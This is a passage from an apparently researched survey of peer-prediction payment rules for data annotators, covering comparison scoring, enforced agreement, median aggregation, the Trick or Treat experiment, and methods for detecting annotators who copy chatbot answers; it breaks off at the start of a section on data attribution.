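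The rule assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if *a* beats *a′* more than half the time and *a′* beats *a″* more than half the time, then *a* beats *a″* more often than *a* beats *a′* and more often than *a′* beats *a″*. It also assumes that nobody can tell which answer is likely to win before reading them.

Under these conditions, Chen, Feng and Yu prove that an annotator whose peers are honest does best by being honest. They also prove that among equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, honesty pays the most, tied only with everyone reversing their labels. Equilibria in which people use different strategies might pay more, but they would require complicated coordination.

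Each person needs to judge only one pair, and no one else has to judge that pair. But the buyer also needs the related comparisons, and adding any that are missing can make a job up to six times as large.

Honest annotators can lose points even when the better answer in each pair wins more than half the time. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. This could happen if A differs from B, and B from C, in one obvious respect, while A and C differ in so many that people find them hard to compare. Honest annotators would then average −0.21 points and could earn +0.21 by reversing every label.

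### Testing the rule on sushi rankings

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on a public dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They focused on 249 women of similar age and background to avoid large differences in taste. For each woman, they drew 100 random sets of three sushi types and two peers, derived the comparisons from the rankings, and averaged the scores. About 76% of the women had a positive average, compared with about half when random choices replaced the rankings.

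The results for all 5,000 people were similar, with 78.5% having a positive average and a mean score of 0.138 points. Strong transitivity held for only 69% of the possible sets of three in the smaller group and 77% in the full dataset, so the rule can work even when some sets violate it.

Nobody in the dataset was earning money under this rule, so the test shows that real rankings score better than random ones, but not that the payments would make people honest or careful. A buyer who removed everyone with a negative score would also have removed more than a fifth of these people. Some were unlucky in the draw, and others presumably had unusual tastes.

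### When there is no common ranking

The rule can handle annotators who make random mistakes about a shared ranking, but it can penalize honest annotators when tastes are opposed. Suppose 70% of annotators rank the three medical answers A, B, C and the other 30% rank them in reverse, with the same amount of random error. Honest annotators in the majority average about 0.15 points, and those in the minority average about −0.15. Anyone who knows they are in the minority can raise their average to about 0.15 by reversing every label. If the two groups are equal in size, annotators who read carefully score no higher on average than those who guess.

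A group may also have no common ranking. If three equal camps rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Every honest annotator in this group averages −0.22 points. A reward model that gives each answer a single number couldn't represent the group's preferences.

Chen, Feng and Yu think their assumption is reasonable where people broadly agree, such as on the quality of chatbot answers, but they expect problems with political opinions. They may be too optimistic about chatbot answers, given how often annotators disagreed in MultiPref, although random error may explain part of the disagreement.

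As with correlated agreement, one remedy is to score annotators against people with similar tastes. Chen, Feng and Yu apply the same formula to social networks, where a person gains by agreeing with a friend and loses by agreeing with a non-friend. They tested this on 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, treating whether a user listened to a given artist as that user's answer. For Lady Gaga, whom about a third of the users listened to, 76% of users had positive scores and the average was 0.37. Random answers averaged close to zero. The average for the Beatles was lower, at 0.137, and the method generally worked less well for less popular artists.

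Buyers rarely know which annotators are friends, but they could look for annotators with similar past labels. Annotators would then have some influence over who their peers are, and the theorem does not cover that case.

### Scores that still work with a pass mark

Because these guarantees cover only average scores, they can fail once pay depends on a pass mark. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues define a stronger property, stochastically dominant truthfulness. This property requires that, when an annotator's peers are honest, honesty gives the annotator at least as good a chance of reaching every pass mark as any other strategy would. Honesty is then the best choice under any pay scheme in which a higher score never means lower pay.

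Correlated agreement lacks this property even with two items and two possible answers. Suppose the buyer uses each item once for the bonus and once for the penalty in the earlier factual-error example, where careful annotators disagree on 30% of items. A careful annotator has a positive average score but scores −1 about 4.5% of the time, when both annotators find an error in only one item and they pick different items. Someone who always says yes always scores zero. A buyer who removes anyone with a negative score can therefore remove careful annotators but never one who always says yes.

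The comparison rule does better here. Lying about one comparison swaps the chance of scoring 2 with the smaller chance of scoring −2, so it never helps an annotator reach a pass mark. The same is true of a total over many comparisons if they are independent.

The lotteries described earlier give any rule with bounded scores this property, but they make the score a less reliable measure of effort. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues measure this with sensitivity, the rate at which the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. With 100 items, turning a plain agreement score into one lottery cuts its sensitivity to a tenth. Holding several lotteries recovers only part of the loss. Correlated agreement still loses at least half its sensitivity, because each separate score uses two items.

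Their enforced agreement rule works without a lottery. If an annotator says yes more often than a quota allows, the buyer changes randomly chosen yes answers to no until the quota is met. Suppose the quota is 50 out of 100 items. A careful annotator in the factual-error example says yes about 55 times and, after the changes, matches a peer on about 67.7 items. Someone who always says yes matches on about 50. With a pass mark of 60, the careful annotator passes about 96% of the time, and the one who always says yes passes about 3% of the time.

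Fixing the number of yes answers stops annotators from changing the spread of their scores by giving the same answer every time. Annotators who lie can then only replace answers that are likely to match with answers that are less likely to match.

The buyer loses some information by overwriting honest answers. In this example, the gap between a careful annotator and a guesser shrinks from 19.5 matches under plain agreement to 17.7. Annotators who know the quota could change their five most doubtful answers themselves. The model leaves this out because it treats every yes as equally certain.

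Using real labels for chemical compounds, the researchers simulated paying a bonus to annotators who scored above a fixed mark. Enforced agreement could produce a given level of effort for less money than the other rules they tried, and its advantage over payment per point grew as the buyer demanded more effort. When the two answers were almost equally common, however, a version of the peer truth serum with lotteries was more sensitive than enforced agreement.

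The guarantee applies only to questions with two possible answers. Extending it to three requires a very restrictive condition on how people's answers are related. If the buyer knows the exact probabilities, a modified version can still make honesty the best way to maximize the average score, but not the best way to reach every pass mark.

Contests are a problem even when questions have only two possible answers. If the buyer rewards the top tenth of annotators, each annotator's reward depends on finishing ahead of others. A false answer can lower both the annotator's own score and that of a colleague whose answers are compared with theirs, so the annotator may rise in the ranking despite scoring worse.

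### Ranking several answers at once

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, extend stochastic dominance to full rankings. Each annotator ranks the same answers. For every pair of answers, the annotator gains a point if a peer puts the two in the same order and loses a point otherwise. With *M* answers, the score against one peer is

score = M(M − 1)/2 − 2d

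where *d* is the number of pairs that the two people order differently, known as the Kendall tau distance. Four answers make six pairs. If one annotator reports A-B-C-D and the other A-C-B-D, they differ on one pair and each scores 4.

This again rewards plain agreement, which discouraged annotators from reporting rare threats. Here it doesn't push people towards the usual answer, because the two answers are in random order and neither ranking is more common in advance. Any sign that A is better therefore raises the chance that a colleague will also prefer A.

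The proof assumes that the answers have an underlying order and that annotators see it imperfectly. For any two answers, an annotator must be more likely to form a given pair of impressions in the right order than in the reverse order. Annotators can differ in accuracy. The Thurstone model, in which people perceive each answer's quality with bell-shaped random error, satisfies the condition. The condition can fail if errors are occasionally enormous or if annotators have opposite tastes.

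If the condition holds and the other annotators are honest, an honest ranking gives the best chance of reaching any pass mark. The proof corrects a false ranking by swapping neighbouring answers one pair at a time, and each swap makes high scores at least as likely as before.

The same method covers simpler reports, such as a list of the top three answers or a division into good, borderline and bad. When annotators rank different subsets of the answers, the buyer should compare each annotator with one randomly chosen peer. Adding up an annotator's scores against several peers can break the guarantee if some peers are much less accurate than others.

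In Chen and colleagues' simulations with 25 annotators and 30 items, honest rankings did better than random ones at every pass mark. On the sushi data, real rankings generally scored higher than random ones, but not at every pass mark. As the researchers made more random swaps in one person's ranking, that person's average score fell steadily. In the simulated data, the new rule was more sensitive than enforced agreement and the 2024 comparison rule as the number of items grew. However, it needs more overlap than the comparison rule because at least two people must judge each pair.

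Everyone could still earn the maximum score by submitting the same ranking. To make this harder, the buyer can shuffle and reword the answers for each annotator, so a plan like "always rank the first answer highest" produces different rankings. If annotators have no common way to identify the answers, ranking honestly earns the highest average score, tied only with everyone reversing their honest rankings.

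Shuffling the answers does not hide their length. If honest annotators agree on 70% of pairs, they average 2.4 points when ranking four answers. If all annotators instead sort the answers by length, they earn the full 6 points without reading them. The 2026 paper states that its guarantee does not cover such shortcuts.

### Written answers

Two useful reviews of the same paper will hardly ever contain the same sentences, so a buyer can't simply count matches. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, ask instead how well one review predicts another. They give a language model the first review and calculate the probability it assigns to the second:

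score = log P(second review | first review)

Suppose the second reviewer complains that an experiment had too few participants. If the model assigns this complaint a probability of 2% with no review as input and 40% with the first review as input, the first reviewer gains log(0.40/0.02), or about 3 points.

A reviewer could earn some of these points by repeating the paper's abstract, because the abstract also makes the complaint easier to predict. A second version of the rule gives the model the abstract from the start. If the abstract alone raises the probability to 5%, a reviewer who repeats it gains nothing, while the one who found the problem still gains log(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1 points. A language model also summarises and rephrases the reviews before scoring, so that reviewers don't earn points for sharing a writing style.

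If the model's predictions are close enough to the true probabilities, a reviewer whose peer is careful and honest can provably gain only a small amount by lying or putting in less effort. Assuming the predictions are that accurate is a strong assumption, and it must also hold for reviews that people write to exploit the model's mistakes.

In tests on reviews from a machine learning conference, Lu and colleagues replaced one person's review with a review by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The average score fell with both models, and fell further with GPT-3.5, the weaker one. Including the abstract made the drop larger. These are old models, and a current one might write reviews that score as well as a person's. The tests also compared each AI review with a human one. If both reviewers used the same chatbot, their reviews might predict each other very well.

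### Annotators who want to change the model

All of these rules assume that annotators want money or a high score. Some, like the contractor who deliberately chose the worst answers, may care more about how the model turns out. An annotator who believes a chatbot is too cautious, or not cautious enough, may also exaggerate ratings to correct it.

Suppose five annotators rate how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 1. Their true opinions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the buyer trains the model towards the average, 0.4. The last annotator can raise the average to 0.48 by reporting 1. The others have a similar reason to exaggerate, so the ratings may reflect how determined people are to influence the model.

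If the buyer uses the median instead, the last annotator gains nothing by reporting 1, because the middle rating is still 0.4. Annotators can move the median only by reporting a rating on the other side of it, which moves it away from what they want. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) traces this result to classical voting theory. The result applies when opinions lie on a single scale and people like an outcome less the further it is from their ideal. Training a chatbot changes many traits at once, so the result does not automatically apply there.

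The median also discards information that could improve the model. Suppose three annotators slightly prefer a medical answer and rate it 0.55, while two doctors recognise that it is dangerous and rate it 0. The median is 0.55, so the buyer trains the model to give the answer. The average is 0.33, which would steer the model away from it. If everyone is honest, the average makes better use of the doctors' ratings, but it also gives anyone who exaggerates more influence.

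Hao and Duan prove that the median's disadvantage need not shrink over time. If one annotator always knows the right answer and two others always report 0.5, the median is always 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 per question no matter how long the buyer has had to learn who is reliable. The common alternative is to estimate reliability from the labels themselves, but annotators can then gain influence by echoing the majority.

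Their own method gives more influence to people whose past reports turned out to be accurate. Each annotator reports a probability, for instance that a road is congested, and the buyer later finds out whether it was. The buyer then multiplies the annotator's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error)

where α is a small number that controls how fast the weights change. The average squared error is lowest when people report the probability they actually believe, so exaggerating reduces their expected weight.

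A cruder formula can have the opposite effect. Suppose the buyer gives a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, a weight of 0.5 for an error above 0.2 and up to 0.5, and a weight of 0 for a larger error. If someone believes congestion is 60% likely, honestly reporting 0.6 gives them an expected weight of 0.3, while reporting 0.8 gives them an expected weight of 0.6.

Hao and Duan prove that over *T* rounds with *N* annotators, the weighted average's total squared error exceeds that of the best single annotator by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). With ten annotators, that limit averages about 0.10 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.01 over 100,000. The buyer therefore gets honest reports and, over enough rounds, accuracy close to the best annotator's.

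This method works only for questions whose answers the buyer can check later, which rules out questions such as how cautious a chatbot should be or which of two poems is better. Hao and Duan also assume that annotators want as much weight as possible for its own sake. An annotator who wanted to change the model could answer traffic questions honestly for months, then use the accumulated weight to push one opinion.

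For matters of taste, the buyer still has to choose between an average, which people can shift by exaggerating, and a median, which doesn't reflect how strongly they feel. Even the median is safe from manipulation only if each person has one account, because someone who controls three out of five accounts can set it to any value.

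## When annotators share an answer that costs no effort

Peer scores reward correlation between annotators' reports, whether it comes from careful reading or from something about the item that everyone can see at a glance. Bonus-penalty scoring removes the gain from always giving the same answer, but annotators can still gain from answers that vary from item to item in a way they can all predict.

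In the earlier example, annotators could average 0.5 points an item by judging chatbot answers only by which model wrote them, compared with 0.195 for careful reading. The feature they judge by need not be related to the truth. They would earn the same 0.5 points by saying yes whenever an item's reference number is even. Raising the pay per point helped when some annotators were guessing, but here it widens the gap in pay between the shortcut and careful reading.

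The gap is large partly because careful people often disagree, while annotators who follow a shared reference number never do. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several peer scores on three million assessments from the online course platform edX. Under all of them, effort raised pay by relatively little because peers frequently disagreed.

### Why peer scores can require more checks

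Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study this problem with the example of students grading one another's essays. A student can read the essay or just glance at its length, formatting and grammatical mistakes. In the simplest version of their model, glancing takes no effort, reveals nothing about the essay's quality and gives every student the same answer.

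A buyer can use most modern peer-scoring rules without knowing in advance how people's answers are related. No such rule can guarantee that honest work pays every annotator at least as well as any other equilibrium. Suppose people would honestly report either of two kinds of signal under the rule, one from reading and one from formatting, and one pays at least as well as the other. The buyer sees only the reports, so the payments would be the same if the better-paid signal were the one from formatting. Annotators would then earn at least as much from formatting and save the effort of reading. Every such rule therefore fails in some situations, though not necessarily in all.

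A buyer with trusted reviewers can check a random share of the reports against the reviewers' answers, and pay for the rest using either a peer score or a flat amount. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that making honesty the best equilibrium for everyone takes at least as many checks with the peer score as with flat pay. Their proof covers every peer-scoring rule of this kind that they knew of, including correlated agreement.

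With flat pay, annotators have to think only about the checks. The share of reports that the buyer must check is

p = extra cost of careful work / (average reward for a careful answer when checked − average reward for the cheap answer when checked)

Suppose the buyer scores checked reports with the bonus-penalty rule at $50 a point, and trusted reviewers agree with careful annotators as often as careful annotators agree with one another. On average, a checked report then earns $9.75 if the answer is careful and nothing if it is based on the reference number. Careful reading costs $2.25 more than guessing, so the buyer has to check 2.25 / 9.75, or about 23%, of reports.

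Now suppose the buyer also pays a peer score of $11.54 a point on unchecked reports. If everyone follows the reference numbers, each unchecked report earns $5.77, compared with $2.25 if everyone reads. Annotators would lose this $3.52 difference by abandoning the shortcut, so the checks have to outweigh it as well as the cost of reading, and the buyer must check about 43% of reports.

This result depends on a demanding standard. A buyer who is content for honesty to be one equilibrium among several may need no checks at all. The comparison also counts only checks and leaves out the cost of rewards, so it suits grades or points better than cash. Under either standard, flat pay has the advantage that careful work is each annotator's best choice whatever the others do. The researchers had used a system of this kind for three years in a large class and report that it worked well.

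Peer comparison can still reduce the number of checks needed if annotators know that their peers have a reason to be honest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown note that honesty is the only equilibrium in the hierarchy of reviewers described earlier, provided the supervisor's checks on the top layer are strong enough and all reviewers know which layer they are in. Reviewers in the second layer have no reason to take a shortcut if they expect the top layer not to take it.

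### The "Trick or Treat" experiment

These theorems do not establish which equilibrium people will choose. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk in a Halloween game. In each round, a computer picked one of two houses with equal probability. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet from the chosen house and reported its kind to a clown, who could not check the reports and paid players by comparing them.

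Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. Everyone earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round, which ranged from 10 cents to $1.50. Before playing, they went through an 11-page tutorial and had to pass a quiz.

The first payment rule compared each player with one randomly chosen peer. Two claims of M&M's earned $1.50 each, two claims of gummy bears earned $1.20 each, and a mismatch earned 10 or 30 cents. The second rule paid $1.50 for any match and 10 cents otherwise. The third and fourth rules compared each player with all three peers and were meant to make coordination harder. Under the third, a player in a unanimous group could gain by switching claims, and under the fourth, a unanimous group earned very little.

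| Rule | Average reward if all are honest | Reward for coordinating | Groups coordinating at the end | Groups honest at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.91 | $1.50 | about 46%, on M&M's | about 5% |
| Second | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Third | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | under 5% | none |
| Fourth | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

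Coordination raised players' average earnings under the first rule to $1.13 a round, 24% more than they would have earned if everyone had been honest. The third and fourth rules discouraged coordination, but only 20% of players under the third and 16% under the fourth were honest throughout, and many of the others seemed to choose at random. In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds told the truth in every round.

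The comparison with flat pay is weaker evidence against peer scores than it seems. Players already knew which sweet they had, so honesty took no effort, while working out a profitable lie did. Annotators, by contrast, have to read the material to answer honestly, and on flat pay they save time by not reading it. The game's fixed groups and repeated rounds also made it easier to coordinate, and its instructions presented false claims as acceptable.

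The experiment also used older payment rules, which score one question at a time. Under bonus-penalty scoring, a group that always claimed M&M's would earn nothing. The experiment is still good evidence that strangers can find a profitable convention without talking, if they can see what the others have been reporting.

### Experiments with better results

In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 payment rules and concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend them. One reason is that most of the rules are too complicated to explain to the people they are supposed to motivate.

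Many experiments have told people that they would earn the most by being honest, without explaining the payment rule. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it reliably improves accuracy. In one study, people asked to imagine donating some of their earnings said they would give 77%, while people who really had to donate gave 44%. Those who were asked to imagine donating and were also told that honesty paid best said they would give 47%. This shows that people believed the statement, but it is little evidence about the payment rule itself. The statement is also false if a shared shortcut pays more, and annotators who do the same job for months may find that out.

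A little evidence supports the rules themselves. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people reported which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Nobody told them that honesty was rewarded, but they saw their score under Prelec's rule after each answer. They claimed to recognise fewer of the invented names as the survey went on.

A 2021 study by Karger and colleagues, which Lehmann also reviews, had 1,284 people on Prolific make ten forecasts. Those whose pay depended on predicting the answers of proficient forecasters were significantly more accurate than those on flat pay, and about as accurate as those whose pay depended on the real outcomes. But the researchers recruited the proficient forecasters separately, so participants could not agree with them on an easier answer. The setup was therefore closer to checking answers against trusted reports than to scoring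 annotators against one another.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) designed a simple payment rule in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*. The buyer announces what share of people it expects to say yes. Everyone who says yes earns the actual share minus the expected share, multiplied by a fixed sum, and everyone who says no earns the negative of that amount. If the buyer expects 40%, half the group says yes and the fixed sum is $10, each person who said yes gains $1 and each person who said no loses $1. Someone whose evidence points to yes will expect more yes answers than the buyer announced, so they will want to say yes.

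In the first experiment, participants could do a tedious task to learn something about the answer, or skip it and answer at random. Paying for accuracy raised the share who did the task by about 23 percentage points over flat pay, and peer betting raised it by nearly two-thirds as much. In the second experiment, a health survey during the pandemic, more people admitted to breaking distancing guidelines under peer betting than under flat pay.

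This is encouraging for jobs where annotators who skip the work can only guess, but such jobs are becoming rarer. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on eight tasks that economists use to make people exert effort, and the best models averaged over 80% accuracy. According to the project's page, one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reached 78% at about 3 cents per 20 runs of a task.

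### Chatbots as a shared shortcut

Annotators who want to follow reference numbers first have to agree on the plan. Annotators who use chatbots don't need to communicate, because two strangers who paste the same item into popular chatbots will usually get the same answer.

In the factual-error example, suppose two annotators copy chatbots that agree with each other on 95% of items and answer yes on 55%, as careful people do. Their answers to different items match 50.5% of the time, so they average 0.95 − 0.505 = 0.445 points per item. Honest annotators average 0.195. At $11.54 a point, copying pays $5.14 an item, compared with $2.25 for reading, and it also takes less time.

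Unlike the reference number, a chatbot's answer is also related to the truth, so an annotator can gain by copying it even if nobody else does. Suppose the chatbot matches a careful annotator 70% of the time, as another careful annotator would. A lone copier then averages the same 0.195 points as an honest colleague and saves $2.25 worth of time, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues compared labels from GPT-4, a 2023 model, with human labels on a real set of preference comparisons. GPT-4's labels shared more mutual information with a person's labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. A single annotator who used GPT-4 would therefore have earned more than an expert under an ordinary peer score.

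Random checks also become less effective, because annotators who copy the chatbot pass many of them. If the chatbot's answers would average 0.145 points against the trusted answers, copying them earns an average of $7.25 on a checked report, only $2.50 less than careful work. Under the formula for flat pay, the buyer must then check 90% of reports, up from 23%. The buyer could instead offer larger rewards on checked reports. But if the chatbot matches the trusted answers as well as a careful person does, no number of checks or size of reward will make reading worthwhile.

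The buyer could check only items where the trusted answer differs from a chatbot's. Annotators who copy the chatbot would fail most of those checks, but any who worked out the pattern could reverse the chatbot's answers to pass. So the checks also have to include items where the two answers match.

*Artificial Effort* suggests looking at how people respond to money. Offering a reward did not systematically change the models' accuracy, so a buyer could give annotators similar tasks with and without a bonus and see whose work changes. However, a conscientious person might work equally hard on both, and would then look like a chatbot on this test.

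### Paying only for agreement that a chatbot cannot explain

A buyer who knows the shortcut can try to remove it from the score. In 2018, Kong and Schoenebeck proposed asking people for both a superficial answer and a considered one, then paying only for agreement among the considered answers that the superficial ones don't account for. Lu and colleagues say this idea inspired their rule for written reviews, which treats a paper's abstract as the shortcut.

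Zhang, Pang and colleagues apply it to chatbots. The buyer doesn't need to ask annotators for the shortcut, because it can put the same questions to a chatbot itself. Their method extends correlated agreement, and the buyer applies it as follows:

1. Have a chatbot answer the items, or a sample of them.
2. Sort the items by the chatbot's answer, so that each group contains only items on which it gave the same answer.
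3. Within each group, give an annotator a bonus for agreeing with a peer on a shared item and a penalty if the annotator's answer also agrees with the peer's answer to a different item.
4. Average the results, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the items.

For a single comparison, the score is

score = T(a, b, k) − T(a, b′, k)

where *a* is the annotator's answer, *b* is the peer's answer to the same item, *b′* is the peer's answer to a different item, and *k* is the buyer's chatbot's answer to both items. *T* is 1 if the two answers count as agreeing and 0 if they do not. On a yes-or-no question, that normally means 1 if they match. With more options, the buyer has to learn from the reports which answers go together within each group.

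The penalty now includes the matches that the chatbot's answer would produce. Suppose the buyer's chatbot agrees with each copier's chatbot 95% of the time and with each careful annotator 70% of the time. Two copiers still agree on 95% of shared items, but their answers to different items from the same group match 90.5% of the time, so they average only 0.045 points. Two careful annotators agree on 70% of shared items, and their answers to different items from the same group match 58.2% of the time, so they average 0.118 points.

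| Annotators | Ordinary score | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 0.195 | 0.118 |
| Both copy chatbots | 0.445 | 0.045 |
| One copies, the other reads | 0.195 | about 0 |

The last row assumes that differences between two chatbots' answers are random. Careful annotators also lose some of their score, because they agree partly on things the chatbot also got right.

The buyer can now solve the problem by paying more, which was impossible before. If copying takes no longer than guessing, annotators are better off all working carefully than all copying once the buyer pays about $31 a point. At that rate, a careful annotator averages $3.63 an item.

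In general, the average honest score is half of the conditioned mutual information:

I(X₁; X₂ | Z) = Σ P(z) Σ |P(x₁, x₂ | z) − P(x₁ | z)P(x₂ | z)|

Here, X₁ and X₂ are the two annotators' considered answers, and Z is the buyer's chatbot's answer. The inner sum runs over all pairs of annotator answers, and the outer sum runs over the chatbot's possible answers. The formula groups items by the chatbot's answer, computes the measure from the earlier section for each group, and averages the results.

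### Strong and weak assumptions

Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers every way of cheating, including reading an item properly and then blending the result with a chatbot's answer. It assumes that, once the buyer's chatbot's answer is known, the answer from a copier's chatbot adds almost no information about the truth. It also assumes that, given both the truth and the buyer's chatbot's answer, the answers from two copiers' chatbots are almost unrelated.

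"Almost" has to be taken strictly. If departures from the first assumption are at most ε₁ and ε₂ for the two annotators, and departures from the second are at most ε, the theorem allows cheating to gain up to

(ε + ε₁ + ε₂)n² + (ε₁ + ε₂)n³

where *n* is the number of possible answers. With a yes-or-no question and departures of just 0.01 each, this comes to 0.28, more than twice the honest score of 0.118 in the example. The true gain may be far smaller, but the theorem would not rule out a large one.

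The weaker guarantee covers only "naive" strategies, in which an annotator either answers an item honestly or reports something that does not depend on their own judgment, such as a guess or a chatbot's answer. Among these strategies, honesty scores highest if, after conditioning, two careful annotators have more in common than either two copiers or a copier and a careful annotator. The example meets this condition, since 0.118 is greater than both 0.045 and 0.

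A counterexample shows how blending can defeat the method. Suppose annotators mark chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. If they report their own judgments, they agree on 90% of shared items and their reports on different items match 62% of the time, for a score of 0.28. If they instead report "safe" only when both their own judgment and their chatbot's label are "safe", they agree on every shared item and their reports on different items match 68% of the time, which raises the score to 0.32. The extra agreement comes from something the annotators' chatbots have in common that the buyer's sample did not capture.

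The counterexample breaks one of the paper's modelling assumptions, that a person's judgment and a chatbot's are related only through the true answer. But the method still fails when the assumption holds, because it is easy to construct counterexamples that satisfy it. Two annotators who combine separate sources of agreement can agree more than they would by using either source alone. Blending is also more plausible than the paper suggests. An annotator who reads an item, asks a chatbot for a second opinion and flags the item if either judgment is negative is using this strategy.

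### Tests on preference and toxicity labels

The researchers tested the assumptions on two datasets. One contains 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged on a five-point scale by two ordinary annotators and two experts. The other contains 3,459 social media comments, which five Mechanical Turk workers each labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. Five language models answered the same questions three times to provide answers for two imaginary copiers and the buyer.

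The strong assumptions failed even when all three answers came from the same model, because the copiers' answers were still related after conditioning on the buyer's answer. The weaker condition held in almost every case where the buyer used the same model as the copier.

The exception was on the preference data, where two GPT-4 copiers still had a conditioned mutual information of 0.256 when the buyer also used GPT-4, compared with 0.225 for two people. If everyone had copied GPT-4, they would have scored about 14% more than if everyone had worked honestly. GPT-4 was also the strongest of the five models.

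The researchers then tested whether the score could identify cheaters. They treated the original annotators as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of the crowd copied a language model, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label.

They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen honest annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The table shows the average results when the copiers and the buyer both used GPT-4.

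| Method | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Agreement that differs from the chatbot | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Estimated error rates | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Conditioned correlated agreement | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The fourth method, known as expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating how often each annotator gets them wrong.

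The new method's advantage is small on the toxicity data but large on the preference data. It was also more robust to unfavorable mixes of cheaters. In the worst tenth of trials on the preference data, its AUC was at most 0.77, compared with upper limits of 0.40 to 0.45 for the other methods. A buyer who relied on one of those other methods could have ranked cheaters above honest annotators.

The conditioned score mostly lost its advantage on preference data when the cheaters copied weaker models. It reached 0.91 with GPT-3.5 and 0.93 with Phi, a small Microsoft model, while the method of estimating error rates reached 0.96 and 0.97. Weak models' answers differ noticeably from people's, so older methods can treat them as outliers. Conditioning helps most when a chatbot's answers resemble human ones, which is presumably more common with current models.

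The method detected GPT-4 users even on the dataset where the weaker condition failed, because copiers made up at most a fifth of the crowd and so were mostly compared with honest people. The results therefore support using the score to look for a minority of copiers, but not to set everyone's pay, because copying could become more profitable as it spread.

Even for detecting cheaters, the score is too imprecise to be the sole reason for removing someone. At an AUC of 0.85, a randomly chosen cheater would score higher than a randomly chosen honest annotator about 15% of the time. Some of the original annotators also scored below the average cheater, though a few of them may already have been cheating.

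The method needs chatbot answers for only some of the items. When copiers made up 15% of the crowd, chatbot answers to half the items were enough for it to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one combination of model and dataset, and sometimes a fifth was enough. A buyer who does not know which chatbot annotators use can calculate the score with several and keep each annotator's lowest result. A copier should score badly with at least one of them, while a careful annotator should score reasonably well with all. This worked when the cheaters chose between two models and the buyer sampled both.

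Zhang, Pang and colleagues also tested a version for written work on reviews of 500 papers from a machine learning conference. They had GPT-4 turn each review into 19 numbers for its verdicts on qualities such as novelty and clarity. They then removed the component of those numbers that pointed in the same direction as the numbers for a chatbot's review, and scored people on the similarity of what remained. This method identified AI-written reviews better than plain similarity did, but the researchers see much room for improvement.

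The cheaters in these tests were all simulated, and they copied a model's answer to every item. A real annotator might use a chatbot only for difficult items, edit its answers or blend them with a personal opinion. Nobody was paid based on the score, so the tests cannot show how people would adapt to it. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier. Current models might explain more of the agreement between humans, or their answers might vary in ways the buyer's sample misses.

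The weakness also affects peer scores for AI systems, such as the method of Qiu and colleagues. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes, and a shared mistake can predict another model's answer very well.

### When the AI's answer is as good as a person's

When a question has a right answer, a buyer may have no reason to stop annotators from copying a good chatbot. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that if the low-effort signal matched the truth perfectly, the buyer would not want anyone to put in the effort to get the high-effort one. The buyer could then pay people only for items where they are likely to improve on the chatbot.

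Conditioning can do harm when the chatbot is more accurate than people, because much of the agreement that remains among annotators may consist of shared mistakes. Suppose a chatbot correctly marks a group of statements as false. Nine in ten are obviously false, and every annotator marks them false. The rest are false statements that 80% of annotators believe, such as "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania." Two typical annotators agree on 96.8% of shared items and match on 85.3% of different ones, so their average score is the difference, 0.115 points. An expert who correctly marks every statement false averages zero, the same as someone who copied the chatbot.

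Zhang, Pang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and intend their method for questions that are subjective or for which human experts are still the standard. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their rule would be largely unnecessary if AI reviews became better than careful human ones.

When annotators report preferences, the buyer still needs people's own views, but the conditioned score measures only what those views add to the chatbot's answers. Someone whose honest taste happens to match the chatbot's earns about as little as someone who copied it. If everyone agreed with the chatbot, the annotators would earn nothing, even though they had shown the buyer that the chatbot's labels were safe to use for this population.

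## Paying suppliers by their measured effect on a model

A buyer can measure how the data affects a model's performance instead of comparing annotators' answers with one another. Copying a chatbot's answers then matters only if it makes the model worse. But when the buyer trains a model on data from several suppliers, it needs a rule for dividing credit for the improvement among them.

### Turning a test score into a payment

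Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, define the value of a group of suppliers S as

v(S) = U(model trained on the data from S) − U(model trained on no supplier's data)

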